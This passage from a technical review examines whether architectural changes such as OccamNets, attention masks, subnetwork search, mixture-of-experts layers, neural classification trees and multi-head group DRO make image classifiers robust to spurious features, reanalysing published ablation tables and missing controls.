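The rerun is less favourable to the OccamNet, whose lead on Biased MNIST fell from 28 points to 13, mainly because the ordinary network did better. Li, Vo and Nakayama had pretrained their ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. When they trained one from scratch for another experiment, it reached only 33.7%. If their OccamNet started from scratch, as its similar score to the earlier one suggests, the comparison favours the ResNet. Even so, switching from a pretrained ResNet-18 to the OccamNet would have lost about six points on the faces and almost five on the X-rays. The OccamNet's large gains come from datasets whose makers pasted the spurious feature into the image.

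### Which parts of the design matter

Shrestha and colleagues removed parts of the network one at a time. Accuracy is again in per cent.

| Network | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| OccamNet with one exit, at the end | 35.9 | 35.0 |
| OccamNet without the region penalty | 48.2 | 37.1 |
| OccamNet with equal loss weights | 66.3 | 40.8 |
| Full OccamNet | 65.0 | 43.4 |

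The region penalty did not help on its own, assuming that the single-exit version kept it. On Biased MNIST, using several exits without the penalty gained 11 points over the ordinary network, while using both gained 28. Most of the improvement on COCO-on-Places also required both.

The gates contributed little. When the loss weights were equal, so that the gates no longer affected how the rest of the network learned, accuracy on Biased MNIST rose slightly. On COCO-on-Places, unequal weights improved accuracy by 2.6 points. The choice of exit also didn't matter much at test time. On Biased MNIST, 60% of the images left after the second block, 27% after the third and 13% after the fourth, but if every image had used the same exit, accuracy would have been 65.1%, 65.5% or 65.5%, depending on the exit. In another run, changing the gate loss cut the share leaving after the second block from 60%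 to 9%, and accuracy changed by less than a point.

The robustness therefore seems to come from training the network to classify at several depths while restricting the image regions it uses. Stopping at the depth each image needs saves computation but does not explain the robustness.

The gates may also rely on the spurious feature. On COCO-on-Places, the exit after the second block correctly classified 42.4% of all test images but only 31.3% of those its gate let exit there. In training, a familiar background was a good sign that the exit would be right, and a gate that learned this would also let images with familiar but misleading backgrounds exit. Consistent with this, 39% of images with familiar, misleading backgrounds left at that exit, compared with only 13% of images with unseen backgrounds, although the network classified the images with unseen backgrounds more accurately.

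Li, Vo and Nakayama found a similar pattern in their own network, which has a classifier after each of its four blocks and a gate that averages the classifiers' predictions with weights that depend on the image. Accuracy on Biased MNIST was 52.1% with classifiers only after the last block and 70.4% with the full method. A version with classifiers at all four depths but none of the method's other debiasing steps reached 67.5%. Replacing the gate with a plain average lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on both Biased MNIST and the X-rays. But the classifier after the third block alone scored 70.7% on Biased MNIST, so the gate mostly kept the weak classifier after the first block, which scored 48.5%, from lowering the average. On the faces and X-rays, the number of classifiers made little difference.

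### The simplicity objection

Shah and colleagues showed that networks can ignore a complex feature when a simple one predicts the label almost as well. A theorem in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes how this happens in a small two-layer network. The core feature is whether two binary inputs differ, which no linear rule can detect, while the spurious feature is linear. During training the spurious feature competes with the core one and eventually suppresses it, and this always happens when the correlation is as strong as possible. If a bias towards simple features causes these failures, a design that favours simple hypotheses seems likely to make them worse.

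On Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues consider a rule that uses every factor at once the most complex hypothesis, and a rule that uses only the digit's shape a simple one. They accept that small or briefly trained models can amplify biases, and they cite a study in which compressing a network hurt minority examples most. They respond that the study did not examine depth, and argue that using only the capacity each example needs makes a network more robust.

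This answer is incomplete, because a rule that uses only the digit's colour also relies on one factor, and it needs few layers and only a small part of the image. Neither preference built into an OccamNet favours shape over colour. If the design works by restricting regions, it should help most with spurious features that lie away from the digit and least with those that belong to it. The results for each factor can be used to test this prediction. "Match" means test images where the factor has the value paired with the digit in training, and "conflict" means the rest.

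| Factor | ResNet-18, match / conflict | Gap | OccamNet, match / conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit size | 87.2 / 31.3 | 55.9 | 94.6 / 61.7 | 32.9 |
| Digit colour | 78.5 / 32.1 | 46.4 | 96.3 / 61.5 | 34.8 |
| Texture | 76.1 / 32.4 | 43.7 | 81.6 / 63.1 | 18.5 |
| Texture colour | 41.9 / 36.3 | 5.6 | 66.8 / 64.8 | 2.0 |
| Letters | 46.7 / 35.7 | 11.0 | 64.7 / 65.1 | −0.4 |
| Letter colour | 45.7 / 35.9 | 9.8 | 64.7 / 65.1 | −0.4 |

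The gaps for the letters disappear and the gap for texture more than halves, but the gaps for the digit's own size and colour stay above 30 points. The OccamNet still relies heavily on colour, which is about as simple as a visual feature can be. The objection therefore holds for simple features of the object itself. It matters less for features elsewhere in the image, because the region penalty can exclude them even if they are simple. The OccamNet classified many more conflicting images correctly for every factor, but each image contains all six factors, so much of this improvement may come from ignoring the letters and texture.

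### Spurious features at different depths

Li, Vo and Nakayama tested whether spurious features appear mainly in the deeper layers, which would support favouring shallow predictions. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on Biased MNIST, fitted new classifiers to the output of each block, and found spurious features at every depth. Texture was easiest to recover after the first block, and size and position after the last. After the last block, the classifiers recovered every spurious factor except texture colour more accurately than the digit.

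*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data and also finds that shortcut learning is spread throughout the network. Shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers by losing the core feature. This loss is consistent with Hameed and colleagues' finding that features from earlier layers can improve a refitted classifier, and it may partly explain why classifiers at several depths help.

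Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024), in *DeNetDM*, argue for a more general rule, that deep networks favour spurious features and shallow ones favour core features. Their theorem concerns features that predict the label equally well but differ in rank, roughly the number of dimensions needed to represent them. The bound on a feature's chance of surviving to depth $d$ is proportional to $r^{-d}$, where $r$ is the feature's rank. If a digit's shape has twice the rank of its colour, this factor is 8 times smaller for shape than for colour at depth 3 and 32 times smaller at depth 5. Shallow networks can also learn spurious features, as the two-layer network in the XOR theorem does.

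DeNetDM separates the spurious feature from the core feature by training a deep and a shallow branch together, adding their features before a shared classifier. The deep branch comes to rely on the spurious feature, which leaves the core feature to the shallow branch. In a second stage, a new network trains alongside the frozen deep branch and also learns to imitate the shallow branch's predictions. The researchers report that when the two branches have equal depth, there is no control over which one learns the spurious feature.

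Accuracy rose from 50.3% with ERM to 85.2% on coloured digits with 1% exceptions, and from 25.8% to 44.2% on small photographs with spurious noise textures. For the photographs, the branches are used only in training and the finished network is an ordinary ResNet-18, so the result is better evidence for a training procedure than for a changed architecture. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues also tuned the branches on a small validation set with labels for the spurious feature, although they list the method in their tables as using no group information.

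### Masks that hide the background

Researchers have proposed many other gates and masks since OccamNets, but few seem to have tested them against the same network without the gate or mask. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this comparison. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention layers let each patch take in information from the others. By the last layer, a patch on a bird may contain information about the forest behind it. Masking the background at that point hides the forest's patches but doesn't remove any information about the forest that the bird's patches have already taken in.

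Their method, iFAM, therefore masks the image before the network that makes the prediction. A first transformer sees everything and sorts the patches into object parts and background. A second one classifies the image from the object patches alone. Its attention between patches $i$ and $j$ gets an extra term,

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if either patch is background}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

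which sets the attention weight to exactly zero whenever either patch is background. The same reasoning may explain why the region penalty in OccamNets failed with a single exit at the end, where each cell already contains information from much of the image.

The researchers tested variants on MetaShift, whose training images show cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and on images of birds from 200 species pasted onto misleading backgrounds.

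| Variant | MetaShift, worst group | Birds, misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 88.6 | 86.1 |
| Soft masks, which reduce background weights without removing them | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| No second stage, mask applied at the end | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| Selection learned from classification alone | 79.1 | 80.2 |

Masking early gained 10 to 13 points over masking late, with no loss on birds against their normal backgrounds. However, removing the second stage also removes an entire transformer. A cleaner control would have kept both stages and given the second one every patch. The high absolute scores are also partly due to pretraining, since Aniraj and colleagues found that fine-tuning the pretrained backbone alone beat earlier robustness methods.

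The last row is relevant to any learned mask. Without the losses that encourage coherent object parts, the mask selects whatever predicts the label, including the background. That variant also used one part instead of four, but the drop is consistent with the general result that labels and inputs alone cannot identify the spurious feature. The part losses add an outside assumption about what objects look like, which can fail. With eight parts on MetaShift, one part tracked indoor surroundings, and worst-group accuracy was only 78.8%. Discarding that part at test time raised it to 81.7%.

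Masking also does not improve accuracy if the network was not already being misled. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2024), in *Masked Attention as a Mechanism for Improving Interpretability of Vision Transformers*, hid the empty background in microscope slides of prostate tissue. Cancer grading was about as accurate as with ordinary attention, but the attention maps became more useful to clinicians.

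Other designs change attention without a separate selection stage. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (2025) adds a branch that restricts attention to patches from the same class of object. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) uses negative attention scores to suppress the background and introduces a measure of how much attention falls on the object. A network that attends more to the object can still rely on the wrong feature of it, as when an OccamNet uses only the digit's region of the image but classifies the digit by its colour.

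### Separate branches for core and spurious features

Using separate branches for class features and spurious features could in principle deal with colour as well as background. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, first use an image generator to split each image into visual concepts, from which they infer a label for the spurious feature. One branch then predicts the class and the other the inferred label. The branches share a frozen transformer, but each has its own small set of learned inputs.

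Before the class branch makes its prediction, the method removes the directions in its features that the spurious classifier uses:

$$\tilde h=(I-BB^{\top})\,h$$

The columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. There are at most two columns when the spurious feature has two values. The spurious branch goes through the same step with the class classifier's directions. This should stop each branch from using the other's information.

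Zhao and colleagues compared one branch with two, using the same inferred labels for both. They ran the comparison once with the concept labels alone and once with additional groups from XRM, which infers groups from two networks' mistakes. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Inferred labels | Branches | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
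| Concepts | one | 85.6 | 84.4 | 75.9 | 87.2 |
| Concepts | two | 83.3 | 88.7 | 71.8 | 88.4 |
| Concepts and XRM | one | 86.9 | 88.9 | 81.6 | 91.3 |
| Concepts and XRM | two | 90.8 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 92.0 |

With the concept labels alone, the second branch helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two. With the XRM groups added, it helped on all four, though the gains on MetaShift and the coloured digits were smaller than the variation between runs. The results were probably mixed because a branch trained on poor labels learns some class information, which the projection then removes from the features that need it. Giving the two-branch network the true spurious labels for Waterbirds instead of the concept labels raised worst-group accuracy from 83.3% to 90.4%.

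## Experiments on subnetworks, experts and tree-shaped networks

Masks and gates can also select parts of the network instead of parts of the image. One approach is to take a network that already relies on a spurious feature and search it for connections that do not.

### Looking for an unbiased subnetwork

In *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) proposed that a network trained on biased data contains a smaller network that relies on core features and does better than the whole when the correlation changes. A subnetwork in this sense is the original network with some of its weights switched off. If $w$ stands for the weights and $m$ for a mask with a zero or a one for each weight, the subnetwork computes

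$$f(x;\,m\odot w),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own mask entry. Gradient descent works by small adjustments, which a mask of zeros and ones does not allow. The researchers therefore learned a probability of keeping each weight, using a smooth approximation to random on-off choices.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with ERM on ten classes of coloured digits, with the digit as the core feature and the colour as the spurious one. They then searched for a mask using data from the same distribution as the test images, where the training correlation no longer held. The resulting subnetwork did better on the test images than the full network, but people with a biased dataset usually lack the kind of data used in the search.

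Kirichenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by refitting only the last layer on balanced data. Both experiments suggest that a biased network still holds information about the core feature, and both needed counterexamples to find it. The mask result is harder to interpret because searching for a mask means choosing whether to keep each weight, which is itself a form of training. Part of the subnetwork's ability may therefore come from the search.

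The method that Zhang and colleagues propose for practical use, modular risk minimisation (MRM), has three steps:

1. Train the full network.
2. Search for a mask that does well on the task and keeps few weights.
3. Return the remaining weights to their initial values and train the subnetwork again.

An "oracle" version of MRM uses extra information about the test data in the second step, while the ordinary version does not. MRM reportedly improved accuracy on several tasks with shifted test data.

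Without unbiased data, the search relies on its preference for few weights to find the core feature. Zhang and colleagues motivate this preference with a linear example in which the spurious feature spans many input dimensions. With enough of these dimensions, a classifier with few weights does about as well as an ordinary one on data like the training data, and better on shifted data. But a colour or a marker on an X-ray may take fewer weights to detect than a digit or a disease. Sparsity would then favour the spurious feature, as simplicity bias does.

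The strength of the correlation matters too. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tested MRM on images with two halves, where the spurious half predicted the label perfectly in training. The subnetworks did no better than random guessing when that half stopped being informative. The paper attributes this to the network having ignored the core half completely, leaving no unbiased subnetwork to find. That may be true, but the search could also have failed because the two halves always agreed in training, so the data gave no basis for choosing between them. On similar images with perfect agreement, Kirichenko and colleagues could still recover some core features from the frozen backbone because they had balanced data.

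*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* raises another objection, that searching for a mask after training can discard core features if the trained network relies on spurious ones. It instead limits the number of active weights throughout training, so that the subnetwork is always too small to hold all the spurious and random features. This again assumes that those features take up a lot of capacity.

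### Learning the mask during training

Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, also train the mask along with the network. They add two penalties that depend on how the units in each layer connect to the next. If $\pi_{pi}$ is the probability of keeping the $i$-th outgoing weight of unit $p$, the penalties for one layer are

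$$S_1=\sum_p\Big(\sum_i\pi_{pi}\Big)^2,\qquad S_2=\sum_p\sqrt{\sum_i\pi_{pi}^2}.$$

If two units share four remaining connections equally, $S_1$ is 8 and $S_2$ is about 2.8. If one unit has all four, $S_1$ rises to 16 and $S_2$ falls to 2. Penalising $S_1$ therefore spreads connections over many units, to make them specialise, while penalising $S_2$ removes units that few later units use. The outcome depends on the weight given to each penalty.

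Ashok and colleagues hoped that the surviving features would be those useful in every training domain. They tested the method on coloured digits, with a correlation between colour and label that reverses at test time. They trained and chose settings using only data with the training correlation. The penalties raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.2% to 38.2% with ERM, and from 67.7% to 71.9% with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features that support the same classifier in several training environments.

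Switching from ERM to IRM gained 32 points, far more than the mask did. This makes sense because neither penalty uses information about the domains. A unit that detects colour can be as widely used as one that detects shape, and only IRM uses information that can distinguish them. On rotated digits, the penalties added at most one point. Ashok and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't report the variation between runs. They also don't compare the penalties with a plain mask that removes as many weights, so the small gains may come from having fewer weights and not from modular structure.

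### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each input. With $N$ experts, the output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}G(x)_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is the weight the router gives it. The router sets all but the $k$ largest weights to zero. Since only the chosen experts have to run, extra experts add parameters but little computation.

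Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners*, argue that this structure suits image recognition. Grey skin is enough to identify an elephant in most photographs, but a drawing may show only the ears, tusks and trunk. If different experts handle different attributes, the network may learn more of them and depend less on any one. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a network generalises to new domains if its structure fits the stable relation between inputs and labels, and fails to if its structure fits the spurious one. Experts could therefore make generalisation worse, and the theorem doesn't establish which relation they fit on a given dataset.

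Their model, GMoE, replaces part of two layers in a vision transformer with experts. The router chooses experts for each patch, so different parts of one image can go to different experts. They compared GMoE with the same transformer without experts on DomainBed, a collection of datasets in which a network trains on some domains and is tested on another. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the unseen domains for models trained in the ordinary way.

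| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Transformer | Transformer with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 42.0 | 48.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| SVIRO | 85.7 | 89.6 | 90.3 |
| Camelyon | 93.1 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| FMOW | 40.6 | 44.8 | 46.6 |

The experts helped on all eight datasets, by 2.2 points on average. The largest gain, 6.5 points, came on Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals taken by cameras at different locations. It is the dataset most like Waterbirds, since each location has its own background. However, the plain transformer did unusually badly there, and the version with experts beat the ResNet-50 by only 1.3 points.

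In a harder test, the networks trained only on paintings and then classified five other kinds of image from DomainNet. Li, Shen and colleagues report that GMoE improved on ResNet-50 by 42.3%, compared with 38.6% for the plain transformer. These are averages of relative gains, and two thirds of GMoE's figure comes from quick line drawings, where accuracy rose from 2.2% with ResNet-50 to 5.3% with GMoE. Average accuracy across the five kinds was 27.0% for ResNet-50, 31.4% for the transformer and 31.9% for GMoE, so nearly all of the improvement came from switching to a transformer.

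The two transformers use nearly the same computation, with 4.6 billion operations per image without experts and 4.8 billion with them. However, the experts add parameters, and the comparison does not control for this. It also measures average accuracy on a new domain, not worst-group accuracy.

Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, make the case for experts at equal numbers of parameters. In their linear model, each expert has its own block of input features. Only one block carries a signal for any given input, but random noise affects all of them. A single dense model has to protect itself against noise from the idle blocks, which it does by shrinking its weights. If a block is active with probability $p$, its signal has variance $s$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best linear models multiply the true weight by

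$$\frac{ps}{ps+\sigma^2}\ \text{(dense)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s}{s+\sigma^2}\ \text{(expert)}.$$

With $p=0.1$, $s=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, the dense model keeps 17% of the weight and the expert 67%. This advantage is real, but it concerns noise, which has no relation to the label. A spurious feature does predict the label in training, so an expert is still likely to use one in its own block. The calculation also assumes that the router always picks the right expert.

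### How a router may divide the data

If training rewards only accuracy, the router may learn to divide examples by the spurious feature. Garg and colleagues described this as a known failing of standard mixtures of experts but did not test it. Li, Shen and colleagues were similarly concerned that a linear router might send all clip art to the same experts, because an elephant in clip art resembles other clip art more than it resembles a photographed elephant. They replaced the linear router with one that compares the direction of each image patch's features with a learned code for each expert, to encourage sorting by attribute rather than style.

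If the Waterbirds training data were split between two experts by background, the expert for water backgrounds would train on 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, and the expert for land backgrounds on 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. If each expert always predicted its more common class, the two together would make the same predictions as a single classifier that uses only the background.

Such a split could work if the classes were balanced within each expert's share. The background hardly varies within a share, so each expert would have to learn to tell the classes apart by the bird. But ordinary training does not balance the classes, and the land expert would have only 56 waterbirds to learn from, without seeing the other 1,057.

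Spreading the data over more experts may cause this problem in general. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examines a model whose router sent most inputs to a few experts. Changing the router distributed inputs more evenly, but accuracy rose only from 66.5% to 67.8%, well within the variation between runs. Among three runs of the original model, the one with the most uneven routing was the most accurate. The paper suggests that using more experts divides the training signal into pieces too small to be useful. However, with six runs per version, the experiment could not rule out a gain of up to about seven points, and it did not test the explanation directly by varying the amount of data.

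### Neural classification trees

Garg and colleagues divide the examples according to the network's mistakes instead of using a router trained for accuracy. Their neural classification tree starts with an ordinary backbone and one head per class. Training runs for up to three rounds, and every leaf splits in two after each round.

Each training example has a leaf number $\ell_t$ in round $t$, which in the first round is just its class. Let $d_t$ be 0 if the network picks the example's assigned leaf and 1 if it picks any other. The example's next leaf is

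$$\ell_{t+1}=2\ell_t+d_t.$$

If landbirds are class 0 and waterbirds class 1, the second round has four leaves: easy landbird (0), hard landbird (1), easy waterbird (2) and hard waterbird (3). The label of a waterbird on land changes from 1 to 3 if the first round misclassifies it as a landbird. From the second round on, choosing the right class but the wrong leaf also counts as a mistake.

Every leaf has its own head, which takes its input from the head above it. An easy child gets a single linear layer, while a hard child gets a small network with one hidden layer because its examples are assumed to need more capacity. Each head learns to classify the examples in its leaf as positive and all others as negative. A second loss keeps the parent heads accurate at their earlier task, so the features they pass down stay useful. In each later round, the new heads train first with the rest of the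 network frozen, and then the whole network trains together. A hard leaf with fewer than 20 examples merges with its easy sibling.

At test time, every leaf produces a score, and the leaf with the highest score determines the class. No component first classifies the image as easy or hard. In the example, leaves 0 and 1 both mean landbird, and leaves 2 and 3 mean waterbird.

The first round is a single pass through the data on Waterbirds and CelebA, because it only needs to produce informative mistakes. Worst-group accuracy after this round was 18.6% on Waterbirds and 23.7% on CelebA. It rose to 87.8% and 86.1% after the second round, and a third round lowered it slightly on Waterbirds and by four points on CelebA. When inferred groups were used to choose the depth separately for each run, final worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, and average accuracy was 92.8%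 and 88.4%.

Garg and colleagues used no group labels to train or to choose settings. Their result on CelebA is the best among the methods they list that don't use group labels. Waterbirds is a slightly easier test because its validation images are balanced.

The next table shows the percentage of test images in each group for which the named leaf had the highest score after the second round.

| Group | Leaf | Share of the group |
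|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | easy landbird | 92.3 |
| Landbirds on water | hard landbird | 82.2 |
| Waterbirds on water | easy waterbird | 89.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | hard waterbird | 74.4 |
| Non-blond men | easy non-blond | 85.1 |
| Non-blond women | hard non-blond | 28.7 |
| Blond women | easy blond | 74.2 |
| Blond men | hard blond | 73.3 |

Most minority examples reach a hard leaf, but a hard leaf can still contain mostly majority examples. Although the Waterbirds test set has as many landbirds on water as on land, at the training proportions the hard landbird leaf would contain about 151 landbirds on water and could contain up to 269 on land. The imbalance is clearer on CelebA. After three rounds, the leaf with the most blond men took 60.3% of them and 14.1% of blond women. Because blond women are much more common, that leaf would hold nearly four of them for every blond man.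 The tree therefore reveals a pattern in the data, but the leaf a single photograph reaches is weak evidence of its group.

### What the tree experiment isolates

With two rounds on Waterbirds, the tree amounts to a four-output classifier that trains on inferred groups and merges them into two classes at the end. The method also balances the inferred groups, using the usual remedies of reweighting and discarding. On Waterbirds, it reweights the loss by leaf size, so an example in a hard leaf with 100 images counts 30 times as much as one in an easy leaf with 3,000. On CelebA, it instead discards examples in each pass to cut every leaf to the size of the smallest.

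The tree thus changes both the architecture and the objective. Separating their effects would require training an ordinary two-output network with the same partition and the same balancing. Garg and colleagues report neither this control nor a tree without balancing, so their results do not show how much the separate heads contribute. JTT, which also upweights a first model's mistakes, reached 86.7% on Waterbirds with a single head. But it used a different first model and tuned with group labels, so it cannot replace the missing control.

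The ablations that they did run vary other parts of the method. Worst-group accuracy is in per cent.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| Backbone and parent heads frozen throughout | 42.3 | 45.2 |
| Linear heads for both children | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| Hidden layer in the easy head, not the hard one | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| No loss on the parent heads | 86.4 | 68.5 |

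Freezing the backbone hurts performance by far the most. New heads on features from general pretraining are not enough, so much of the benefit must come from how the balanced leaves change the backbone. A reweighted network also changes its backbone. Extra capacity in the hard heads adds about two points. The loss on the parent heads matters greatly on CelebA, but it is part of the training objective rather than the tree's shape. For each ablation run, the researchers reported whichever of the second and third rounds had the higher test accuracy, so the scores are slightly optimistic.

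Comparisons with other methods are also inconclusive, because Garg and colleagues tuned their own method with 50 to 100 trials per dataset but copied the Waterbirds and CelebA results of all eight baselines from earlier papers. The copied ERM results, 63.3% on Waterbirds and 40.3% on CelebA, make the tree's lead look large. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% and 79.7% from ERM after a wide search, although they used group labels to choose the settings.

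Garg and colleagues ran five of the baselines themselves on two other datasets, where the tree had no clear advantage. In telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when the training data contained few eights, the tree's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 97.1% for DFR, 96.7% for ExMap and 93.9% for ERM, whose figure was copied rather than rerun. On photographs of skin lesions, the tree scored 0.959 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.958 for EIIL and 0.957 for DFR, ExMap and ERM. On a five-class set of coloured digits, where the baseline figures were again copied, it reached 72.9%, close to EIIL's 72.8% but below the 74.5% to 78.5% of JTT, GEORGE, CnC and group DRO.

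### Whether modules specialise

The case for experts and trees depends partly on the claim that their components have different functions. Li, Shen and colleagues found that two of GMoE's experts consistently received background patches in pictures of birds, while others received wings or legs. Garg and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each leaf. Easy leaves responded to water or to coloured stickers next to skin lesions, while hard leaves responded to the bird or the lesion.

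These observations are encouraging but indirect. An expert that processes the background still passes its output to the layers that make the prediction, and those layers may rely on it. The paper's heatmaps cover only five randomly chosen images per leaf, and heatmaps cannot show that a prediction would change without the highlighted region. High accuracy doesn't establish specialisation either. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) points out that a mixture can be accurate overall while its experts remain hard to tell apart, particularly when they produce similar outputs.

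A stronger test is to remove a component and see what fails. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) did this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* with Command A+, a language model with 218 billion parameters. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every expert layer uses 8 of its 128 routed experts, plus one that is always active. They recorded which experts the router favoured for each of six subjects or languages, and used this to define six families of 16 experts. They fixed these families and their expected roles before removing anything, so they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the results.

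They then blocked each family in turn and measured the harm, meaning the increase in the model's loss when predicting text. A family counted as a module if removing it harmed its own area more than removing 16 random experts did, and harmed every other area at most a third as much as its own. A strict version of the rule also had to hold after allowing for sampling error.

| Family | Harm to its own area | Upper limit for random experts | Worst harm to another area | Passes the strict rule |
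|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | no |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | no |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | no |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | no |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | no |

Only the Arabic family passed. Spanish and mathematics also passed without the allowance for sampling error, but Spanish by only 0.002. The mathematics family also looked less separate when the researchers measured accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 points on general questions, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Arabic also passed in a version of the model with more precise weights.

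Five of the six families mattered in their own areas, but most also mattered in others. How often the router used an expert also did not predict its importance well. Blocking up to 32 of the experts most widely shared between subjects lowered scores on general questions by only about 11 points, which suggests that other experts could do much of the same work.

Salomone and colleagues studied languages and skills in one very large model, so their count is little evidence of how often experts specialise in other settings, such as on backgrounds in an image classifier. It does weaken any argument that infers an expert's function from the inputs it receives, including the argument from GMoE's background experts. Garg and colleagues do not report testing the leaves of their classification tree in the same way, but this would be easy because their method already blocks unused leaves. If the hard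 landbird leaf is specialised, blocking it should cause many errors on landbirds on water and few on landbirds on land.

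## Experiments that combine worst-group training with a changed architecture

Garg and colleagues' classification tree changed the architecture and the objective together. The best available way to find out which change matters is to compare models with a changed architecture, a worst-group objective, both, and neither. This comparison measures the effect of each change alone and shows whether the benefit of one depends on the other.

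Let $A_{00}$ be the accuracy with neither remedy, $A_{10}$ with the objective alone, $A_{01}$ with the architecture alone and $A_{11}$ with both. The interaction

$$I=(A_{11}-A_{01})-(A_{10}-A_{00})$$

measures how far the benefit of the objective depends on the architecture. If accuracy is 60% with neither remedy, 75% with either one and 80% with both, the objective adds 15 points to the ordinary network but only 5 to the changed one. The interaction is then −10, which means that the remedies largely do the same work. If it is zero, their benefits add up.

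The four networks also need the same pretraining and group labels, and each needs to be tuned separately. Two studies come close to this design, and their results seem to conflict on which factor matters.

### MEDRO: one head for each group

In 2025, Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended group DRO from one head to several. Their method, MEDRO, puts $m$ heads on a shared backbone, one for each of $m$ groups. If $R_{i,j}$ is the average loss of head $i$ on group $j$, the objective is

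$$\min_\theta\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_{i,i}(\theta)+\gamma\max_{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_{i,j}R_{i,j}(\theta)\right].$$

The first term keeps each head's loss low on its own group. The second term is the worst-case loss over all $m^2$ pairs of head and group. Its weights $\lambda_{i,j}$ add up to 1, and training shifts them towards pairs with a high loss, as group DRO does with groups. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

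The pairs matter because an image's group is unknown at test time, so any head may have to process any image. MEDRO either averages the heads' scores or uses a gate that weights the heads according to the backbone's features. Jeong and colleagues trained the gate separately, on validation data with group labels.

They use "group" and "environment" interchangeably, but their Waterbirds example has a head for land backgrounds, which include both kinds of bird. The difference matters because a head assigned only to waterbirds on land could minimise the loss on its own group by always answering "waterbird", and only the worst-case term would discourage this.

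### Whether MEDRO reduces to group DRO

Jeong and colleagues claim that MEDRO becomes group DRO when the weights on all mismatched pairs are zero. This is wrong if the heads stay separate, because each head would then be trained only on its own group, whereas group DRO trains one classifier on all groups.

Their proof assumes identical heads and compares only the worst-case terms. With identical heads, the full objective is

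$$\sum_{g}L_g+\gamma\max_g L_g,$$

where $L_g$ is again the loss on group $g$. The first term is the reweighting objective, in which all groups count equally. With four groups and $\gamma=0.5$, the worst group gets at most a third of the total weight, while group DRO can give it nearly all. MEDRO with identical heads is therefore a compromise between reweighting and group DRO, and it approaches group DRO only when $\gamma$ is very large.

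The worst-case term alone also has the same minimum as group DRO, even though it covers every pair of head and group. Each head is a single classifier on the backbone, so the highest loss over all pairs cannot fall below the minimum that group DRO could reach. Copying group DRO's best head $m$ times reaches that minimum, so only the first sum favors heads that differ.

If the heads are linear layers, averaging them gives a single linear layer with averaged weights, so the finished network no longer contains the architectural change. Separate heads can then help only by changing how the network trains. A gate's weights vary from image to image, so heads combined by a gate do not reduce to one fixed linear layer.

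Jeong and colleagues tested on Waterbirds whether separate heads help in training, by penalizing differences between the heads and gradually strengthening the penalty. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% with a negligible penalty to 83.9% with a very strong one, about the same as group DRO's 84.1%. This suggests that MEDRO's objective needs separate heads to outperform group DRO on this dataset, though the fall is not much larger than the variation between runs.

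### What MEDRO gains, and from what

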